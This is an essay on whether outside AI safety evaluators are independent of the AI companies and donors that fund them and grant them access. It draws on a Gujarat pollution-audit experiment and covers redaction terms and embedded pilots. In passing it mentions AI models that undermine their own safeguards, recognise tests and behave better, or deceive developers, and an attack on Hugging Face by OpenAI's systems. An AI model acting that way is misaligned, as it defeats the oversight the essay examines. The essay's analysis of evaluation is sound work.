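In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing testing groups too close to the top AI companies. On 28 November, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman made a more detailed version of this criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Transluce had set up the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, which called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's own members are not. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities create or support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the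 checks.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the argument with a diagram of these connections, which he made with extensive help from AI. Company announcements and the evaluators' own donor lists confirm several of the links, though not all lead to METR. Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021 and named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as lead investor, with Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also participating. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state investment fund that co-led Anthropic's May 2026 round, lists the trading firm Jane Street and the investment fund Situational Awareness among the round's significant investors.

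| Investor in Anthropic | Link to METR | Link to other evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz (2021) | METR's list names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures | Coefficient Giving funds Epoch AI ($47.8 million) and AVERI |
| Jaan Tallinn (2021) | METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances | Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000, and the fund gave it another $646,000 |
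| Eric Schmidt (2021) | Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, is a donor | Schmidt Sciences also funds Epoch AI |
| Jane Street (2026) | Individuals from the firm are donors, but METR does not list the firm itself | None listed |
| Situational Awareness (2026) | None listed | Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave Epoch AI $200,000 in January 2025 |

METR's list ends with "many others", so a funder it doesn't name may still have given METR money. The table also can't show which early investors still own their shares, because some may have sold them or given them away.

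Epoch AI has the strongest funding connection to Anthropic, because the main backer of its dominant donor was an early investor in the company. The connection is weaker at METR, which names several donors with ties to Anthropic investors but also many with no obvious ties. A diagram that uses the same line for a $200,000 gift and a $22.7 million grant makes the two groups look equally dependent.

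Bak-Coleman expects some readers to reply that wealthy donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and links to a profile of Moskovitz and Tuna. After such a transfer, the couple can no longer get richer from those shares. But whichever charity holds them (some critics say it is Good Ventures) will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Moskovitz's fortune also comes largely from Facebook, now Meta, one of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

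His comparison with oil companies goes too far in one respect. In his example, the companies appear to stand behind the charity, whereas Pew and Packard are not arms of an AI developer. METR examines both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an investor in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI but would lose from one on Anthropic. Coefficient's staff have also pointed out that several of its grantees regularly criticise the leading AI companies and propose rules that nearly all of those companies oppose. The money may still have an effect, but these points make it hard to argue that the donors are simply buying protection for one company.

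Bak-Coleman thinks the public's trust matters as much as any actual bias. He quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, whose test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. METR applies this test to staff who work on a risk assessment, and Bak-Coleman would also apply it to donors. That seems fair, and outsiders could judge for themselves if METR published the size of each large gift.

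### Shared staff and outlook

People move between developers, donors and evaluators, even when the organisations don't fund each other. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Ajeya Cotra worked on AI at Open Philanthropy before joining METR's technical staff. Kit Harris joined METR after seven years at Longview, whose pooled funds support METR.

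The closest personal tie involves METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, which leaves open when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the post. Curi also mentions that Joe Benton had recently left Anthropic to join METR, and METR's staff page now lists Benton.

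AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models. They are largely right, because someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its faults are likely to be, and few people outside the companies have trained one. METR says it avoids conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments of companies. Disclosure helps with a marriage or a former job, but less with a shared outlook, because people rarely see their own assumptions as a conflict.

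The criticisms about shared money and shared outlook imply opposite mistakes. If donors' investments influence evaluators, the evaluators' reports would likely be too favorable to AI companies. If effective altruism influences them, the reports would likely exaggerate the chance of disaster and neglect everyday harms. The same group could have both biases, for instance if it took extreme risks very seriously but trusted one company's staff to manage them. The best check would be for groups with different donors and beliefs to repeat each other's tests.

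Anthropic's success may soon make the problem of shared money much larger. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer estimated that, at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, those pledges were worth about $38 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had given in its history. The pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to global health or other causes. But many Anthropic employees are also likely to give to AI safety groups.

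Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which says that outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. He has also noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best suited to be those reviewers. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares might satisfy the policy even if most of its donors own them.

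METR does not accept donations from current Anthropic employees. In March 2026, Transformer found that three other AI safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from AI developers' employees.

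## When developers pay for their own evaluation

Developers can afford far more testing than donors are likely to fund, and they need to know what their models might do. But they also hope for good results, and that can affect what the public reads even if every evaluator is honest, because the company paying for the work also makes many of the decisions about it.

### How payment biases results without fraud

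The developer chooses the evaluator. Suppose five honest groups rate the danger of the same model on a scale from 0 to 100. Their methods differ, so they arrive at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and the true figure is 50. A developer that knows their earlier work can guess which group will give the lowest rating and hire only that one. The public then sees a rating that is ten points too low, even though nobody has lied. Over several years the stricter groups lose work, and some may close or soften their methods.

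Next, the developer and the evaluator agree on what to test. An evaluator can show that a model refuses to help with bioweapons without testing how it behaves when it runs unattended for a week. A developer can set such limits even when it pays nothing. METR takes no money from OpenAI, but its first embedded assessment there will focus on a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by reward). Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities within that run. That run is probably the one most worth examining, but the assessment could miss a problem in another run.

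The evaluator also has to think about the next contract. Suppose the developer may spend another $4 million with the evaluator, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work from 10 percent to 30 percent. On average, the harsh report would cost the evaluator $800,000. Few evaluators would hide an obvious danger to avoid that loss, but a report also involves many closer calls, such as whether an odd result deserves another week of testing. People who would never fake a number can still settle most of these in the client's favour. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests.

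The client may also buy other services from the evaluator. In their Tech Policy Press plan for funding AI assessments, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie use the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. An auditor that also consults for its client risks losing both kinds of work if it displeases the client. American law now restricts what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still choose and pay them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but even that did not become law.

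Individuals can gain from a developer even when their employer doesn't. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 19-page independence rules. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether an evaluator works for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not a job the evaluator has just left or hopes to get. One person on METR's November review of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so a careful reader could have learned of the talks, but not from the checklist alone. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

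Credit ratings provide some evidence that payment matters. Companies that issue bonds often pay the agencies that judge how safe those bonds are. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the theory, but the two agencies may also have differed in other ways. Only an experiment can separate the effect of payment from everything else, and the best one available concerns factories in India.

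### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases and sends a report to the state regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so auditors probably often skipped some of the measurements.

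Together with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues changed this system for some plants and left it alone for others. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of these, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
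- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" would happen, but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise back-checks at some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

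Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particles in their boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59 percent of plants over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Many auditors had apparently made up readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

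Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that rate by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 in 100.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself, the researchers found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when the plant was under the new rules and no longer the firm's paying client. So the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

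Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator applied penalties. Plants slightly over a limit rarely faced closure or had their electricity cut off, but those more than ten times over did in over 70 percent of cases.

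The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme values, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, they would still want a reputation for leniency, because it would bring them clients.

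### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that changing how auditors were hired and paid changed what the same audit firms reported. Relying on evaluators' integrity is therefore not enough. Limiting how long an auditor can work for a plant is not enough either. Gujarat already made plants change auditors after three years, but when every auditor depends on clients, a plant can replace one lenient auditor with another.

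The size of the effect in Gujarat doesn't carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling cheap reports that hardly anyone read, and many of them invented data. No similar evidence exists against the main AI evaluators, whose reports are public and read by many experts eager to find mistakes. In AI, bias is more likely to come from the choice of tests and the wording of conclusions, neither of which the Gujarat study measured.

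Back-checks can show whether a pollution reading was right, because a college with the same equipment can measure it again. Two competent AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, so it would be hard to pay them by accuracy. Repeating the tests would be easier, though, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for years, while smoke is gone within minutes. If the developer allowed it, a second group could repeat a sample of the first group's tests on that copy. Surprise checks of this kind would catch careless work and selective reporting, even where they couldn't settle larger questions such as whether the model would deceive.

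Random assignment works best with many companies and many evaluators, but only a handful of developers build the most advanced models, and few groups can test them. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues expect this problem in complex fields such as financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

The plants also had to submit audits and faced real penalties, which could include losing their electricity. About 30 percent still submitted no report in a given year, some because they had closed or no longer qualified. A developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them, and it doesn't face that kind of penalty for a bad report. Better reports may therefore have less effect on AI developers, at least until the law attaches consequences to them.

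### Anthropic and Accenture

Under Anthropic's deal with Accenture, announced on 18 September 2026, Anthropic chooses and pays its own evaluator, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, red-teaming models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) and testing their safeguards. Anthropic wrote that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) called these sums commitments, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording.

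Anthropic's share comes to $200 million a year if spread evenly. That is nearly three times the total commitments METR had secured by August 2026, although "capacity" could include Anthropic's own tools and staff as well as Accenture's fees.

Accenture is also Anthropic's customer and business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies move from trying out AI to relying on it. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Stanciuc, by September 2026 Accenture used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other organisation.

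These ties may matter more than the evaluation fee. Accenture's consultants have been helping clients build on Claude, and its own programmers use it at work. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, its report could upset those clients and raise awkward questions inside Accenture. Accenture would have a reason to hope for a good result even if it evaluated Claude for free.

Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a week before the December announcement with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). It depends less on Claude as a result, because it could steer clients from one developer to the other. But if a report made businesses nervous about AI agents in general, Accenture could lose work involving both developers.

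As a heavy user of Claude, Accenture also has good reason to look for its faults. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the testing. This is an advantage, but a customer can learn about a fault and work around it without telling the public, so the deal's value to outsiders depends on what Accenture publishes.

In its October post ruling out financial or operational dependence, Anthropic also named Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture probably meets the financial condition because it has many other clients. Faculty might not, if most of its evaluation work comes from Anthropic. The operational condition is harder for Accenture to meet because its programmers use Claude Code on such a scale.

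Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. Anthropic says it also works with other evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. This could allow the kind of comparison that Strobl and Xia made between credit-rating agencies. METR lives mainly on donations and Anthropic pays Accenture, so if both assessed the same model on the same questions, a consistent gap between their conclusions would be a warning sign, though not proof that money was the cause, because METR's donors may have their own influence. The comparison would be cheap to try, and Anthropic could arrange it without waiting for anyone else.

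### Evaluators with products and investors

Some evaluators also sell products, which can bias their reports in either direction. Apollo Research promotes Watcher, its monitoring product, on the web page announcing its work with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. One of their questions is whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model that was trying to undermine its own safeguards.

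If Apollo finds that existing monitoring misses a lot, that will be an important safety result and also good publicity for Apollo, which sells monitoring. If it hopes to sell to OpenAI, it also has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. Neither incentive is a reason to dismiss its findings, since people who build monitoring tools are likely to know how they fail. Income from a product can also make an evaluator less dependent on donors and on any one developer. But readers of Apollo's reports should know whether OpenAI or its competitors buy the product, and how much of Apollo's income comes from it.

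Goodfire also has ties to Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025, well before Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, it could gain from a Goodfire report that damaged OpenAI. But Goodfire's owners may not want to offend OpenAI, which was reportedly interested in buying the company and could return with a higher offer. There is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

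Bak-Coleman points out that the AI Evaluator Forum's rules would make Goodfire disclose Anthropic's stake but would not forbid the arrangement. He adds that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion can join the debate but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule for AI, Goodfire could supply technical evidence about OpenAI's models, but another group would decide whether the models were safe.

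That would also suit Goodfire's work for OpenAI. OpenAI wants Goodfire to monitor and debug a training run, and says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He seems right on both counts. Helping a developer make a safer model is valuable, but it isn't an independent check, and if Goodfire helps to fix a model during training and then assesses the result, it is partly assessing its own work.

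### A common pot

A pooled fund would stop each developer from paying its own evaluator. In their July 2025 plan, Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, move them to a different developer after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

The idea has a precedent in Germany. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of a group of inspection bodies that now check cars, medical devices and much else.

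Each developer would contribute, for example, 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending is money for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. At the time, Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, which gives

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. They compare this with what large American companies typically pay their financial auditors. The true contributions might be smaller, because the $19 billion and $100 billion seem to include spending unrelated to AI.

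The contribution rises with capital spending, so a company that spent $200 billion would pay $100 million. But capital spending is an awkward basis for a developer that rents its computers, since the cloud company that owns them buys most of the equipment. Revenue would be easier to measure. At the annual revenue rates that Epoch AI's newsletter reported for late August 2026, 0.05 percent would be $32.5 million for Anthropic and about $20 million for OpenAI.

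Anthropic expects to spend $200 million a year under the Accenture deal, six times what its share of such a fund would be.

A pool would reproduce only half of the Gujarat reform. It would take the choice of evaluator and the payment away from the company, but the plan has no surprise back-checks and no reward for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews important work. In Gujarat, however, separate institutions repeated the measurements, and auditors knew that any reading might be repeated. A fund could copy this by setting aside a tenth of its budget for repeating tests.

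### Who would run the fund

Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would start the fund, so the companies under evaluation would help set up the institution that evaluates them. A pool stops one company from favouring a friendly evaluator, but it doesn't remove the interests that all developers share. For instance, none of them wants tests that delay releases by months, and a board full of developers could quietly favour quicker tests.

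Koivula and Tlaie would guard against this by having an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from both industry and civil society. They cite the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund, which combines company money with philanthropy, as a precedent. They say an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, "initially" ran it independently. That qualifier matters because whoever can replace a fund's manager has the final say over its money. An assessment fund would need rules that prevent its contributors from replacing its manager, and from cutting their payments after a bad report.

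The fund would also have to decide who can evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie suggest requiring strong security and a record of red-teaming. Both are sensible, since evaluators would handle secrets worth billions of dollars. But a group can usually build a record of testing unreleased models only if developers give it access, so the fund could keep favoring groups that developers chose in the past. Setting aside some money for newer groups to repeat published tests would let them build a record without a developer's invitation.

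The conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover past jobs, job offers, investors and products as well as fees. If they were too strict, hardly anyone would qualify. A fund could instead publish every tie and exclude people only from the assessments their ties affect, as the heart associations do with votes.

The hardest problem is that developers don't have to join. A developer that left would save its contribution and also escape evaluation, so the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out.

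A voluntary fund would also struggle to punish companies. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against evaluators, but the obvious one, expulsion, would free a company from the payments and the tests. Expulsion would be a punishment only if membership had benefits, for example because large customers refused to buy from developers outside the fund or insurers charged them more.

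A developer that wanted to act sooner could set up a small version alone by giving an independent nonprofit five years' money in advance, with no right to take it back, and letting the nonprofit choose the evaluators. An evaluator that wrote a harsh report in the first year could then expect work in the second, but the nonprofit would still depend on one company when the five years ended. There is a partial precedent in credit rating, where a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required rating agencies to collect payment upfront.

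## How evaluators depend on developers for access and permission to publish

METR accepts no money from AI developers, but it can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. The developer decides which models an evaluator can use, how much free use it gets, what internal information it sees and whether it gets access again the next year. An evaluator that wants future access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody there ever says so.

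### What a developer can give or withhold

METR relied heavily on Anthropic when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement. It worked mainly from its own earlier research and from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR also ran a few tests of its own, for which Anthropic gave it ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card.

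An evaluator without an access agreement can test a model once it is on sale, but will miss a lot. Apollo Research points out that the danger from a model depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. An outsider needs the company's internal records to study either problem.

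Developers usually leave the choice of method to the evaluator. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes this work as open-ended testing in which the groups use their own methods. But OpenAI still decides which groups get access and what they can test.

Access is harder to replace than money. If METR loses a donor, another can make up the difference, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access, and each could end it.

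A developer also takes a risk when it drops a well-known evaluator. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, so either would attract attention if it dropped METR just after a harsh report. A little-known group has much less protection, because the public will probably never hear about it if a developer decides not to invite the group.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

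For METR's study of internal AI agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with METR their models' raw reasoning and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report.

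The companies had no right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its reports for approval, so this arrangement gave it more independence.

But any company could leave without the public knowing before it approved the use of its information. If two of ten companies left a study like this because the findings would embarrass them, readers would see eight companies without serious problems and might conclude that such problems don't exist, when a fifth of the original group had one. The effect on METR's pilot was probably smaller, because four of the biggest developers stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether anyone else joined and left. METR could solve this by naming the participants at the start, although some companies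 might then refuse to take part.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. Readers therefore rely on METR's view of what is important when it writes that it knows of no other important redactions.

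METR also admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected its decisions. It required a fairly strong reason to object to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

That last admission may be less serious than it sounds, since any careful author drops weak claims. But METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. If it dropped ten weak criticisms and kept ten equally weak compliments, the report would be too favorable overall even if every sentence in it were accurate. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for voluntarily describing these pressures. The missing comparisons between companies are a more definite loss, because a customer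 or regulator may care most about which company is more careful.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily in METR's next large study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

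METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

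Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a competitor would benefit from knowing exactly which uses of AI speed up research. But the same reason applies to almost any strong evidence on this question, because the more clearly a document explains how Anthropic got faster, the more it would help a competitor. Anthropic can therefore justify redacting the best evidence first.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't see it. A second evaluator with access to the same material could show whether METR's reading was the only reasonable one without making Anthropic's secrets public.

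Even so, the public learned something from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

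Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact the review and removed much of the evidence, but METR could still disagree in public.

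METR also kept its access after an earlier disagreement with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and METR thought the survey as a whole was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and agreed with it only because other evidence had appeared since. METR also published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, but told readers to use the original. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for a much deeper study. This case involves only one evaluator and one developer, but it suggests that public criticism does not always end the relationship.

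### The embedded arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR on 15 October 2026. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

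Press accounts emphasized different parts of the arrangement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that METR could publish its conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) focused on Anthropic's power to require redactions of some sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, as the November study showed, because METR can publish a conclusion Anthropic dislikes but may have to leave out the evidence for it.

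OpenAI made separate agreements with four groups. The table compares the main terms at the two developers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo Research, plus staff from Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Length | Started by 15 October 2026; Anthropic's chief executive had pledged "ongoing" access | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December. METR: two planned assessments, the first on one training run |
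| Access | Comparable to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring data, agreed separately with each group |
| Pay | METR accepts none | METR and Transluce accept none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
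| Publication | METR publishes its results, with no company veto over conclusions | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: one report, on released models only. Goodfire: some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Conflicts and cooling-off | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods, which are minimum gaps between working for one side and working for the other. The protocols also cover disputes and "responsible disclosure", an idea from computer security in which a company gets time to fix a fault before anyone publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors' findings were published. A delay makes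 sense for a method of breaking a safeguard, which criminals could copy the same day, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning, which early publication would not help anyone exploit.

### Why critics say OpenAI's pilot falls short

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce staff can use a handful of models and read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can use this review to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

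Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. The rule makes that less likely, since an employee with a complaint may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation.

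Apollo also needs OpenAI's help to publish what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Some rule like this is reasonable, because an engineer can be wrong or know only some of the facts. But readers learn little from a reported refusal if Apollo can't also tell them what it asked OpenAI to confirm.

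Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but can't publish any results about such models. This limit is harder to defend, because the danger from unreleased models is a large part of the case for putting evaluators inside companies. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management according to OpenAI's structure. The committee can act on the findings, but the public won't be able to check whether it does.

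OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

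Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a separate agreement, without mentioning the pledge. His reading seems fair. A limited pilot is a sensible way to start, because a company can't responsibly give newcomers full access in the first week. But evaluators who need permission to speak to most staff don't have "employee-like" access in the ordinary sense of the term.

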